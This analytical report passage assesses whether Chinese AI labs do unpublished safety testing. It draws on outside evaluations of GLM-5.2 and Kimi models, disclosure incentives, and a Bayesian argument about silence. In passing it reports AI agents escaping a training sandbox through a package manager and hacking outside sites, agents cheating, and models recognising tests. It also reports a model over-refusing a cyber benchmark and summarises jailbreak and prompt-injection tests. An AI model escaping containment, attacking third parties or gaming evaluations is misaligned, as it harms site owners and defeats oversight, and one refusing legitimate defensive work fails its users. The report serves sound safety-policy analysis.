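CAISI finished testing GLM-5.2 on 8 July 2026, about three weeks after Z.ai released it. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) notes that Z.ai had reported no results of its own on cyber capabilities, agent security or safeguards. Any strength CAISI found in those areas could therefore be evidence of work that outsiders had not seen.

CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers. It used the compressed version that Z.ai seems to offer customers, and reproduced two of Z.ai's published benchmark scores to rule out a faulty setup. It then ran several tests of safeguards and security.

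| Test | Design | How GLM-5.2 did |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious cyber requests | 30 single requests with an openly harmful purpose, tried alone and with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks | Refused most of them either way |
| Exploit development | 10 tasks in which an agent builds an attack on a known flaw in browser software, over as many as 300 turns | Never refused |
| Sensitive biology questions | A private set, scored on whether the model answered and in how much detail | Answered less often than other Chinese models, much more often than American ones |
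| Hijacking with public attacks | 31 attacks hidden in emails, calendar events or documents, with four different aims | Never hijacked |
| Hijacking with tailored attacks | An automated search for attacks that work on the particular model, repeated five times | Held out longer than other open-weight models, but less long than American closed models |

The two cyber tests produced seemingly contradictory results. Both involved the same kind of dangerous work, but the 30 requests stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose and the exploit tasks did not. GLM-5.2 seems to have learned to recognise bad intentions in the wording of a request, which is roughly what content-safety training teaches. Under the filing standard, models are scored on their answers to questions, so a developer could meet it without checking what an agent does over hundreds of steps.

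The lack of refusals on exploit tasks means that Z.ai had not trained the downloadable model to withhold this kind of help, at least in the form CAISI requested it. This could have been a deliberate choice rather than carelessness, because security staff also write exploits to confirm that a flaw is real before they spend time fixing it.

GLM-5.2 was good enough at hacking for that to matter. It scored 21.4% of the available points on the full exploit benchmark, compared with 38.1% for Claude Opus 4.8, 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that it was the most cyber-capable open-weight model at the time of testing. On narrow cyber tasks, it was about level with Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier.

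The hijacking results are the assessment's best sign of unseen work. Z.ai had published nothing on the subject, yet none of the public attacks succeeded against its model. Those attacks may have been in the model's training data, but that would not explain why it also withstood attacks designed for it longer than other open-weight models did. Z.ai probably did some work on this problem that it didn't report. It had a commercial reason to do this work, because few customers would buy an assistant that follows instructions planted in a stranger's email. The results provide little evidence about whether Z.ai also does hidden work on weapons or loss of control.

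CAISI tested the American models through cloud services with their public safeguards switched on, including any separate classifiers that screen requests. It ran the Chinese models without such additions, because a person who downloads the weights would not get them. This is a fair comparison of what an attacker can obtain, but a less fair one of how much safety work the companies do, since the test did not cover any protections on Z.ai's own service.

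### SaferAI's result and what happened next

SaferAI, a non-profit that also rates companies' safety frameworks, tested the same model, GLM-5.2, and got a worse result. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive-cyber or dual-use biology tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark on it. SaferAI placed GLM-5.2's cyber and biology capabilities only a few months behind those of Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, although the unfinished benchmark makes the cyber comparison with Claude less certain.

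SaferAI's cyber result agrees with CAISI's result on exploit tasks but differs from CAISI's result on 30 openly malicious requests, most likely because SaferAI also gave the model tasks without stating a harmful purpose. In biology, "dual-use" means that the same task can serve medicine or a weapon. A developer could reasonably want its model to help with many such tasks, but helping with all of them is harder to defend. If a developer had identified the most dangerous biology tasks and trained its model to avoid them, the model should have refused at least a few of SaferAI's tasks, unless SaferAI chose only fairly mild ones.

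Claude's result also has a drawback, because a model that refuses nearly every cyber task refuses to help people who defend networks. A high refusal rate therefore shows that a developer did some safety work, but not that it chose sensibly which requests the model should refuse.

Z.ai changed its approach two months later with the staged release of GLM-5.3. GLM-5.2's behaviour in June makes it unlikely that Z.ai was already applying strong protection against exploit development, though it may have been assessing cyber risk all along without saying so publicly. The model's growing skill, the criticism of GLM-5.2 published only weeks earlier, or both may have prompted the change.

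### Kimi K3 and the limits that followed

Moonshot's models are a harder test of the inference, because the company disclosed a real safety measure that outsiders would have struggled to detect.

CAISI and UK AISI jointly tested Kimi K3 in July 2026. K3 did better than GLM-5.2 on their preliminary cyber evaluations, and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploit development or offensive cyber operations. This evidence suggests Moonshot had applied little protection against users seeking help with hacking.

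However, K3 was much less dangerous than the best closed models. It did not achieve arbitrary code execution, the most severe outcome, on any of the 41 exploit tasks, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The most capable proprietary models achieved it on an average of 20 tasks with their safeguards off. If Moonshot had run a similar test before launch, it could have concluded that K3 didn't need stronger protection. An outsider who examined the weights could not tell whether Moonshot had made that decision or had failed to test the model.

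Kimi K3.1 Pro followed in October. Removing cyber material from its training, as described earlier, cut its score on Moonshot's own hacking test by about a tenth, but only Moonshot has the unfiltered version needed to measure this. An outside tester would compare K3.1 Pro with K3, find the newer model better at hacking, and probably conclude that Moonshot had done nothing to limit it. Observers learned of the filtering because Moonshot announced it, and Concordia AI covered it in its newsletter on 29 October. If another developer had filtered its training data without announcing it, outside tests would probably have missed it.

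As a rough test for such filtering, a model whose developer removed cyber material should be weaker at hacking than its general ability would suggest. CAISI's figures for GLM-5.2 suggest the opposite. Its overall ability matched GPT-5.2, from December 2025, while its cyber ability matched Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. The two-month difference is small, but the figures show no sign that Z.ai held back the model's hacking skills.

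DeepSeek's V4 Pro comes slightly closer to the pattern expected from filtering. It was about level with GLM-5.2 on software engineering and science but scored 32% on CAISI's hacking puzzles, compared with 39.3% for GLM-5.2. This is weak evidence of filtering, because CAISI estimated DeepSeek's score from a subset of the puzzles, and Z.ai may have trained GLM-5.2 more on this kind of task.

### Concordia's monitoring platform

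Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform tracks models from 15 leading developers in China and abroad, so it can show whether a company's safeguards improve from one release to the next, which a one-time assessment of a single model cannot. It covers cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. In each area, Concordia scores a model's capability and its safety, then combines the two scores into a risk index.

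The first report, for the third quarter of 2025, provides a baseline. Its figures come from *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* and cover all the models Concordia tested.

| Benchmark | What it measures | Stronger models | Weaker models |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciKnowEval | Refusal of harmful biology requests | 40% of models refused over 80% | 35% refused fewer than 50% |
| SOSBench-Bio | Refusal of harmful biology requests | 15% refused over 80% | 35% refused fewer than 20% |
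| SOSBench-Chem | Refusal of harmful chemistry requests | 30% refused over 80% | 25% refused fewer than 40% |
| StrongReject | Resistance to 31 jailbreak methods | 40% scored above 80 | 20% scored below 60 |
| MASK | Honesty | Four models scored above 80 | 30% scored below 50 |

Only the Claude and GPT families consistently scored above 80 on resistance to jailbreaks. If any Chinese developer was privately doing comparable work on misuse, it had not produced similar results by late 2025. But weak safeguards were also common outside China. The loss-of-control index rose sharply for Grok, the American company xAI's model family.

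The trends for individual companies are more favourable to the hypothesis. The risk indices for DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax rose early in the year and then fell in the cyber, biological and chemical areas. Quietly strengthened safeguards would produce this pattern, and none of the three developers had a published safety framework at the time. The index for Tencent's Hunyuan models, by contrast, rose sharply in biology. A falling index could also mean that a company had released a smaller or less capable model, so deciding between the two explanations would require the separate capability and safety scores for each release.

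Concordia AI's report for the first quarter of 2026, published on 29 May, found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety on loss of control stagnated. The finding covers the whole field, so it can't be attributed to Chinese companies in particular. But it fits what else is known about Chinese developers, who have regulatory and commercial reasons to teach a model to refuse harmful requests and far fewer outside reasons to make it honest about its own actions.

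Stagnation is limited evidence of missing work because the measures are indirect. Concordia treats dishonesty as an early warning sign because a dishonest model might misrepresent its abilities or intentions. Other tests measure the skills a model would need to escape control. UK AISI warns that even a perfect score on its self-replication benchmark would not necessarily mean that a model could copy itself in practice or would try to. Some loss-of-control work also leaves no trace in the released model. For example, DeepSeek contains its agents in sandboxes during training, which no test of the downloaded weights would reveal.

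Concordia launched version 2.0 of the platform in Shanghai on 19 July 2026. In an update on 12 August, it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. Since the index includes capability, it can rise even if developers' safeguards stay the same or improve a little. The new version may also have changed the tests or the scoring, which would make the old and new figures hard to compare. The increase is a good reason to want stronger safeguards, but it does not show that any Chinese company reduced its safety work.

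Concordia has business ties with DeepSeek and Z.ai, which might make it reluctant to publish bad results about them. But the first report's low scores for most models suggest that it does not suppress unwelcome findings in general.

### Other sources of good behaviour

Strong safeguards can come from work unrelated to severe risks. Training a model to pass China's filing tests probably also makes it more likely to decline an open request for help making a bomb or a virus. The effect may not extend far into scientific questions. In the Beijing benchmark described earlier, Moonshot's K2.5 resisted jailbreaks on content far better than K2, but it gave unsafe answers to hazardous biology and chemistry questions more often than K2 did.

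Imitation could have a similar effect. Developers sometimes use distillation, training a model on a stronger model's answers, and the new model may pick up refusals along with skills. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that the analytics company Graphistry had suggested GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Graphistry did not prove this, and Z.ai did not respond to Axios. GLM-5.2 answered far more of CAISI's sensitive biology questions than the American models did, which gives only limited support to the idea that its caution came from them. However, some of the American refusals may have come from separate classifiers, which a company that copied only the answers might not reproduce.

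Good results on loss of control are harder to explain in these ways. In the Beijing tests, Z.ai's GLM-4.7 nearly always stopped when a person told it to, which content rules don't require. This could still be a by-product of training a coding agent to follow instructions, and customers want agents that stop when told. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, a concern that BABL AI's *International AI Safety Report Warns of Emerging Frontier Risks as Capabilities Accelerate* describes.

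### Why open weights complicate the inference

Developers have less to gain from building safeguards into a model's weights because attackers can remove them from a downloaded copy. Tse and colleagues add that further tuning can accidentally weaken a model's safety training, even when the data is harmless. Testers who want to learn about a developer's safety work therefore have to examine the original weights, since a modified copy may have lost some of its protections.

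A developer that takes this problem seriously may instead screen requests on its own service, give security partners early access, or keep its most dangerous model private. None of these measures would improve the refusal rate of a downloaded model, so poor refusals are weaker evidence about an open-weight developer than about a company that controls all access to its model.

Outsiders could close part of this gap by sending the same requests to Z.ai's hosted service and to the downloaded weights. CAISI did not query the hosted service, and cautioned that tests there might give different results, especially for security and safeguards. If the hosted service refused many more requests, the difference would reveal protections that CAISI's method missed. The requests would need to cover exploit development and hazardous biology, because a filter for political content could explain a difference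 on almost any other topic.

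## Why a company might test and not publish

Outside tests can't show whether a developer measured a danger and kept the result to itself. What we can infer from its silence depends on what the developer would gain or lose by publishing.

### Incidents that only the authorities hear about

China's National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Management Measures took effect on 1 November 2025 and apply to every network operator in the country, according to Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Framework* (2025). An operator has at most four hours to report an incident above a certain threshold, such as a leak of personal information about more than a million citizens, and must then file a full report. But Colville points out that the company doesn't have to tell the public. US federal law has no comprehensive public disclosure requirement either, though OpenAI and Anthropic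 have disclosed several incidents anyway.

TC260's September 2025 guide to AI emergencies likewise tells companies to notify regulators of significant incidents, according to AI Safety in China. One of its examples is an AI system that shares hacking techniques, which the guide classes as a content problem. Officials could therefore learn about some cyber misuse that never becomes public. Inside Privacy's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law and Incident Reporting Regime* reports that amendments expanding enforcement of the Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026. The amendments give companies more reason to be careful about what they tell the government, without giving them a new reason to disclose incidents to anyone else.

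These rules cover incidents that have already happened. If a developer's own tests show that a model could help design a pathogen, no incident has occurred, so the reporting rules probably don't apply. The rules help explain why outsiders might never hear about an agent escaping from a Chinese laboratory, but not why a company would not publish a routine evaluation.

Political habit may matter more than the text of the rules. Colville notes that public information about emergencies in China has declined under Xi Jinping. Kendra Schaefer, who heads technology policy research at the consultancy Trivium China, said on the Trivium China Podcast that she expects Beijing to close itself off after a major AI incident rather than share what happened, judging by its handling of COVID-19. She also argues that China takes AI risk seriously but rejects the premise that its own progress is the problem.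 A company that announced a severe danger in its newest model would come uncomfortably close to endorsing that premise.

Leaks are also less likely because many Chinese labs have no whistleblower policy. Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack against it before OpenAI did, but Colville doubts that outsiders could rely on a victim in China to do the same.

### The list that Z.ai took down

Separate rules govern how companies disclose software flaws, which AI models can now find by the thousands. In 2021, China's industry ministry suspended Alibaba Cloud as a cybersecurity partner for six months because it had not promptly reported a critical flaw in Log4j2, a widely used piece of logging software. BestHub's *Why Alibaba Cloud Was Suspended Over Unreported Log4j2 Vulnerability* describes the case.

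Z.ai was at first quite open about the flaws that GLM-5.3 found. When it launched the model in August 2026, it opened a public website to track them. The site listed 2,436 vulnerabilities, 1,097 of them critical or high in severity. The oldest dated from 1981, and the average flaw had gone unnoticed for 26.6 years.

Only 53 of the flaws were public. Z.ai was withholding the rest while it notified the affected projects, according to My Big Plunge's *China's Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*. This is a good reason for secrecy, because details of an unrepaired flaw would help attackers.

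The ledger later disappeared from Z.ai's website, where the company now says it will publish future findings through state vulnerability databases. Colville sees this as evidence that the government controls disclosure even when a lab wants to disclose. He may well be right, but he cites neither an order from officials nor an explanation from Z.ai. The company could also have decided on its own that advertising more than 2,000 unrepaired flaws was unwise. Z.ai had claimed that the ledger listed only flaws that were already public, which is hard to reconcile with a front page that counted 2,383 others.

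The change was also smaller than it sounds. Five of the six newest entries on the ledger's front page already had numbers from the China National Vulnerability Database (CNNVD), and all six had numbers from the international CVE system. CNNVD also makes some information public. In April 2026 it issued a bulletin on a surge in AI-related flaws, according to Trivium China's *China's vulnerability database flags surge in AI security flaws* (2026).

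Outsiders mainly lost an easy way to link the flaws to the model. The ledger showed in one place how many vulnerabilities Z.ai attributed to its work with GLM-5.3 and how serious they were. Readers of a general database would have to work this out entry by entry, and could do so only if the entries credited the model.

The case doesn't show that Chinese companies can't publish dangerous-capability evaluations. The ledger lists flaws in other people's software, not what the developer's own model can do. Z.ai also published GLM-5.3's hacking scores, and there is no sign that officials objected to them.

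### When a known danger leads to restrictions

A company might still worry about what officials would do with a bad result. Graylin and colleagues cite reports from July 2026 that Beijing was considering tighter export controls on advanced AI models. Officials had earlier met large technology companies to discuss limiting foreign access to the most capable models, including unreleased ones. Lab leaders told Graylin they were under no government pressure to keep their weights private, so either they had not heard of the plan or it was narrower than the reports suggested.

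Such controls would be expensive for the labs. Graylin reports that text and general-assistant services earn little in China and that foreign demand now drives growth. A developer that relies on foreign demand for growth has a reason not to publish evidence that its model belongs in the restricted category.

A reported danger can quickly stop a company's sales. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every user worldwide, citing a reported jailbreak and foreign access to models with hacking skills. Anthropic complied within hours, although it disputed how serious the jailbreak was. About two weeks later the department let it restore Mythos 5 to roughly 100 vetted American organisations, according to SecureWorld's *Alert*. A Chinese executive could easily conclude that it is better not to give officials such evidence, even though the order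 did not follow from a safety test Anthropic had chosen to publish.

But Chinese officials don't always dislike news of a dangerous capability. Three days after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, Beijing Daily, the city's official newspaper, celebrated the model's hacking scores as a major breakthrough and called cybersecurity an important field of international competition. It also reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5 was still ahead at exploiting flaws. It did not mention the ledger or Z.ai's decision to delay releasing the weights for safety reasons.

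Companies also worry about foreign governments. Those Graylin met complained more about US export controls and blacklists than about tariffs, and Alibaba and Tencent are lobbying to get off lists they consider unjustified. Critics in Washington are looking for evidence that Chinese AI is dangerous. *Red Lines* (2026), from the US national security think tank CNAS, has a chapter on how China's advanced AI threatens the United States and another that assesses the risks of current Chinese systems. A Chinese developer's own report that its model could help with a biological weapon would be very useful to those critics.

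Z.ai's openness about GLM-5.3 drew criticism from a competitor. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that three days after the announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, publicly warned about open-weight models with hacking skills near the state of the art. But not publishing can also be used against a company, as when Transformer cited DeepSeek's failure to report safety tests as an argument for chip controls. If critics will use both bad results and missing ones, a company with reassuring results should want to publish them.

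### What customers and investors reward

No Chinese law requires a developer to publish a dangerous-capability evaluation, and there is little sign that customers ask for one. Customers do complain about harms they can see. In September 2026, Chinese developers found that Z.ai's coding assistant, ZCode, was uploading their code to overseas cloud servers without their consent. Z.ai apologised, disabled some features, released the assistant's source code and promised to publish an outside security assessment. The Indian Express' *China's Z.ai disables AI coding assistant features after security issue* calls this a rare public disclosure of a security breach by a Chinese AI lab.

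Z.ai disclosed the problem only after users had found it. A programmer can check whether a tool has copied a folder, but can't easily find out whether the model behind it would help someone make nerve gas, and might not care when choosing a coding assistant. Customers therefore put much less pressure on companies to disclose severe risks than to protect their data.

Investors could make a listed company more cautious about publishing test results. By June 2026 Z.ai's share price had risen nearly 820% since its Hong Kong flotation in January, according to the South China Morning Post's *Zhipu AI's stock rockets after Chinese firm makes GLM-5.2 open source*. Much of that value depends on expected sales, which a foreign ban or a delayed model could reduce. But investors may see some dangerous capabilities as good news. When Anthropic named GLM-5.3 in a report, China's *Securities Times* put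 the model's stronger cyber ability in its headline.

Hacking skill is unusual among dangerous capabilities because a company can sell it. The model card for *GLM-5.3* lists "Emergent Cyber Capability" next to coding among the model's improvements, and states that this capability developed faster than Z.ai had expected. A company would not advertise a model's emergent ability to design pathogens. This could explain why the recent results from Z.ai and Moonshot cover cyber risks and not biological ones. Alternatively, the companies might have tested less in biology.

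Commercial interest can influence when a company discloses test results, as it did with Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Z.ai released the model in June, and CAISI found that the company had reported no cyber results for it. In August Z.ai published several for GLM-5.2, because they made GLM-5.3 look better by comparison.

| Test of hacking skill | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
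| ExploitBench | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym, tasks completed in two hours | 29 | 105 | 181 |
| ExploitGym, tasks completed in six hours | 39 | 130 | 247 |

These are Z.ai's own figures, reported by My Big Plunge and CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*. The GLM-5.2 score on ExploitBench is close to the 21.4% that CAISI measured, which makes it more credible. Z.ai may have run these tests on GLM-5.2 only in August, as a baseline for GLM-5.3. If it ran them before June, it had evidence of a dangerous capability at launch and didn't share it.

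### Reasons to publish

Companies that could lose foreign customers over a bad safety result also have a reason to publish a good one. Trivium estimates that roughly 70% of derivative models on Hugging Face now build on Chinese models. A bank or government agency choosing among these models would presumably prefer one with credible safety results, and Chinese developers could use such results to answer critics who want to keep their models out of Western markets.

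Companies that want a good scientific reputation also have a reason to publish. Fu Hongyu of Alibaba and Wu Shaoqing of DeepSeek co-wrote an article in *Science* about Chinese AI regulation. According to AI Safety in China, it urged Chinese developers to be "more transparent and evidence-based" in showing how they make frontier systems safe. DeepSeek's account of R1 in *Nature* included a safety evaluation, so at least one company has published safety work alongside prestigious research. Publishing can also help with recruitment, since safety researchers want to know that an employer will take their work seriously. ByteDance announced its new department while it was hiring abroad.

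General secrecy can't explain why these companies publish so little about safety, because they regularly release detailed papers on their models' training and performance. DeepSeek has described how its agents tried to cheat and crashed its systems. Z.ai describes its training methods and publishes benchmark results in which rival models beat its own.

The companies are selective about what they disclose. Capability papers attract users and engineers, while publishing a weapons evaluation brings fewer benefits and more political risk. That could lead a company to keep its evaluations private. But a company that had never run any would also publish detailed capability papers and no weapons results.

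### Safety as a compliance obligation

After meeting the labs in July 2026, Graylin had the impression that they treat safety as a compliance obligation rather than a research priority, which supports this simpler explanation. Contacts close to the regulators told him that "safety" in practice meant security and control of information. He found comparatively little attention to biological, chemical or nuclear misuse.

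If Graylin is right, companies have no need to hide anything. Staff find out what the rules require, test for that and send the results to the regulator as part of the filing. The required tests are about content, so companies never measure whether their models can help with a weapon, and they have no results on severe risks to publish.

Triolo was more impressed. He thought attention to loss-of-control, cyber and weapons risks was beginning to grow, and noted that major developers had taken part in technical workshops with safety institutes. But taking part in a workshop doesn't show that a company ran evaluations and kept them private.

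Soon afterwards, several companies did more than any known rule required. Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights, Moonshot removed hacking material from its training data, and DeepSeek published its framework. Moonshot may have been anticipating a rule. Graylin's account probably describes most companies quite well up to mid-2026, but it is less reliable for the rest of the year.

### What silence proves

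Bayes' rule shows how these incentives affect what we can infer when a company publishes no dangerous-capability results. It states how likely something is after we see a piece of evidence:

P(work | silence) = P(silence | work) × P(work) ÷ P(silence)

Here "work" means a substantial testing programme, and P(silence | work) is the chance that a company with such a programme publishes no results. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the reasoning and are not estimates for any real company.

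Imagine 200 companies, half of which do substantial safety work. Of the 100 that don't, 98 publish nothing and two each publish an isolated result. Suppose first that companies often keep their tests private, so that 60 of the 100 that do the work also publish nothing. Then 158 companies publish nothing, and 60 of them do the work. Learning that a company publishes nothing therefore lowers the probability that it does substantial work from 50% to about 38%.

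Now suppose that companies with a programme nearly always publish, and only 10 of the 100 are silent. Then 10 of the 108 silent companies have a programme, and the probability falls to about 9%. Silence is therefore much stronger evidence that a company has no programme than it was in the first case.

The starting probability matters too. Someone who accepts Graylin's account might start well below 50%, while someone impressed by ByteDance's safety staff or Z.ai's survey answers might start higher.

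| Probability of substantial work before considering silence | After silence, if 60% of companies with a programme are silent | After silence, if 10% are silent |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 17% | 3% |
| 50% | 38% | 9% |
| 75% | 65% | 23% |

The evidence favours an assumption much closer to 60% than to 10%, at least for the period before late 2026. An assumption of 10% would suit a country where the law, customers or competitors made publication normal. In China no law requires it, customers rarely ask for it, and a bad result could lead to restrictions at home and abroad. Companies also appear to have done work that they did not publish in full. Z.ai described internal tests to the Future of Life Institute without releasing the results, and GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking unusually well although Z.ai had reported no work on hijacking resistance. Even DeepSeek's December policy, in its top tier, calls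 for an internal record that the remaining risk is acceptable.

The figure shouldn't be close to 100% either. Companies do have reasons to publish, and several acted on them in 2026. As more do so, silence from the rest will become more informative. Silence is already more informative about cyber risks than about biological ones, because a strong cyber result helps sell a model. If Qwen scored highly at finding software flaws, Alibaba would probably want customers to know, but it would have much less reason to publish a test showing that Qwen could help someone make a pathogen.

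Many silent releases from one company are not much stronger evidence than one that it does no testing. If a company with a testing programme decided separately whether to publish for each model, with a 60% chance of silence each time, five silent releases in a row would lower the probability that it has a programme from 50% to about 8%. But a company probably has one policy for all its models, and if that policy is never to publish such tests, the fifth silent release adds almost nothing to the first. SemiAnalysis's finding that only 31 of 857 releases had published safety results is therefore best treated as evidence about the habits of nine companies, not as more than 800 separate signs that the work doesn't exist.

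## Whether undisclosed safety work lowers global risk

Suppose a Chinese developer tests an unreleased open-weight model and finds that it gives untrained people real help in making a pathogen. The company delays the release, retrains the model, tests it again and tells nobody. The public is safer than if the company had released the first version, but a rival about to release a similar model doesn't learn what the test found.

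Besides making the developer's own model safer, safety work can lower risk by giving other developers methods to use, letting outsiders check a company's claims, warning governments, and reassuring rivals who might otherwise cut corners to keep up. The extent of these other benefits depends on who hears about the work.

| Benefit of the pathogen test | If the company tells nobody | If it tells only its own government | If it publishes |
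|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own model is safer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Other developers can use the test or the fix | Only if staff take it to a new employer | If officials pass it on | Yes, given enough detail |
| Outsiders can check the company's claim | No | Officials can | Partly |
| Governments get a warning | No | One does | Yes |
| Foreign rivals have less reason to rush | No | Probably not | Perhaps |

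The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) notes that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 after pre-release tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Governments in many countries could learn of these results from the report, whose advisory panel includes a Chinese representative. If DeepSeek or Moonshot had found the same result and kept it private, the company could have added safeguards to its own model, but other developers and governments would not have been warned.

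### The case for counting hidden work

A safety test can directly reduce harm even if the developer never discloses it. How much harm it prevents depends on what else an attacker can get. Delaying a model achieves little if people can already download another one that gives the same help, so a delay achieves much more when the model would have been the most capable one available for download. An undisclosed test at a leading open-weight developer could therefore prevent more harm than a published test at a company whose models are well behind.

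Some findings are also dangerous to publish. A full account of the pathogen test might include the questions that got the most useful answers and the trick that got past the model's safeguards. Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe argue in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) that publishing a software flaw often helps defenders more than attackers, but that we can't assume the same about AI research. One reason is that defenders may have no adequate countermeasure. A software company can often fix a flaw in days, whereas a vaccine takes much longer to develop and distribute.

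This is a good reason to withhold the details, but not to hide that the test took place. The company could announce, without publishing any of the questions, that it had tested whether its model would help with pathogens, that the result had crossed its threshold, and that it had delayed the launch.

Competition provides another argument for secrecy. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models several teams that race to build the first very powerful AI and can go faster by skimping on safety. In the model, the danger increases when the teams know more about one another's capabilities. Publishing a dangerous-capability evaluation reveals capability, so it could spur a competitor on. Beijing Daily's celebration of GLM-5.3's hacking scores suggests that this worry is realistic. But the model is very simple, and its result doesn't cover knowledge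 of precautions. A company could describe its safeguards in detail while saying less about how capable its AI is.

### The case for discounting it

When a company tests its models in secret, outsiders cannot catch its mistakes, and mistakes are becoming easier to make. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a developer could miss a dangerous capability.

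The choice of test matters too. If Z.ai had privately tested GLM-5.2 only on openly malicious requests, and not on CAISI's exploit tasks, it could have concluded that its safeguards worked. Publishing the test would lead to a correction only if someone noticed the gap, but anyone who did could run the missing test on an open-weight model.

Secrecy also limits how much one careful company can lower the total risk, because an attacker needs only one dangerous model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of seven developers has an independent 20% chance of releasing a dangerous open-weight model. The chance that at least one of them does so is:

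1 − 0.8⁷ ≈ 79%

In a hypothetical field of seven developers, each has an independent 20% chance of releasing a dangerous model. If one starts testing in secret and never releases such a model, the chance that at least one of the other six does is 1 − 0.8⁶, or about 74%. If it also publishes its methods and the other six use them to halve their own risk, that chance falls to 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47%.

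The larger reduction depends entirely on the other companies using the methods, and the risk stays at 74% if they don't. That could easily happen, since there is no indication that the companies whose models the Shanghai AI Laboratory tested have adopted its published defences. The calculation also treats all seven developers as equally important, so it understates the value of secret testing at whichever company has the most capable model.

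Colville reports that Zeng Yi, the Beijing safety researcher, warned in his September article for party officials that an AI equivalent of Chernobyl is only a matter of time if the world keeps putting competition ahead of governance and covering up problems in "information silos".

Undisclosed safety work can't reassure a rival. After Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for American labs to pace their development, the Trump administration replied that the United States couldn't risk slowing down because China wasn't, according to Kendra Schaefer on the Trivium China Podcast. If a Chinese lab had secretly delayed a dangerous model that month, nobody in Washington could have taken the delay into account.

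A public delay might not have changed the administration's position, though. It rejected any regulation of AI, and Beijing rejected a coordinated slowdown. China Daily, a state newspaper, called Amodei's proposal a "self-serving bid for profit". Publication can reassure governments, but those that distrust each other can easily dismiss what they read.

### Unpublished work at American laboratories

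An unpublished safety test deserves the same credit whether an American or a Chinese laboratory ran it. It may make the company's model safer, but it doesn't help or reassure anyone else. American companies also choose much of what they disclose. Bengio and colleagues found that most risk management was still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions had begun to require some practices by law.

The attack on Hugging Face shows that American disclosure can depend on the victim. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July 2026. OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to the technical report it published in August. OpenAI therefore did not yet know what its agents had done when Hugging Face made its announcement, and a rule requiring companies to publish their known safety problems would not have helped at that point.

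OpenAI's later account was useful to other developers. Colville explains that the agents first got out of their sandbox through an internal package manager (a tool that fetches software components) that had internet access. Any company that trains agents in sandboxes can now check for the same opening. If OpenAI had fixed its own system and said nothing, its competitors would have had to discover the problem themselves.

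OpenAI has also acknowledged that its agents hacked into other websites, including an Australian government data portal, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Because of these disclosures, outsiders know more about the risks at OpenAI than at most Chinese companies. A Chinese company with similar incidents might have reported them only to the authorities, so the disclosures are not evidence that OpenAI's agents are more dangerous than Chinese companies' agents.

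A system card contains specific claims about a named model, so outsiders can test the released version, compare the results and ask why the company left something out. Readers can also notice when the company drops a test from its next card, which they could not do if it had never mentioned the test.

But a company chooses which tests to include in its system card and runs many of them itself. Some use versions of the model without the usual safeguards, and outsiders often can't get those versions. A card issued at launch also can't cover later accidents or incidents the company hasn't discovered. American system cards therefore deserve credit for making some safety work checkable, but not for work that readers only assume was done.

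### Confidential sharing and audits

A company can get some of the benefits of publication by sharing a safety finding with a few people in confidence. If a company warned officials, as Z.ai says it would, they could repeat the test, ask for the release to be delayed and check whether other companies' models had the same problem. This would also protect people outside China if it kept a dangerous open-weight model off the internet. But the officials would have to understand the result and be willing to delay a national champion's release.

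Sharing with a foreign institute would do more to reassure other countries, and there is a precedent between allies. In 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI gave the British and American safety institutes early access to an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and to o1, respectively. The institutes jointly tested both models before release, then published reports on their findings.

A Chinese developer would have more to fear from such an arrangement. CAISI, the American institute, is part of the Commerce Department, which also administers the export controls that Chinese companies complain about. A bad result could become an argument for further restrictions. An institute in a country that both sides trust, perhaps Singapore, would be more likely to get access, though it would need the staff and computing power to run serious tests.

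Auditors could also publish only a verdict. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) suggests giving independent auditors secure access to private information so they can check a developer's claims. An auditor could announce that a particular version of a model stayed below a stated limit for help with dangerous biological tasks, while keeping the test questions and answers secret.

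A verdict like that would be worth little unless the limit were public, the auditor chose the tests, and the auditor agreed in advance to publish a failure as well as a pass. CAICT's certificates don't meet the last condition.

Concordia is a paid partner of DeepSeek, so it also matters that sceptical readers can examine its assessment of V4-Pro for themselves. If Concordia had published only the word "pass", they would have had to trust its judgement.

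### The US–China dialogue

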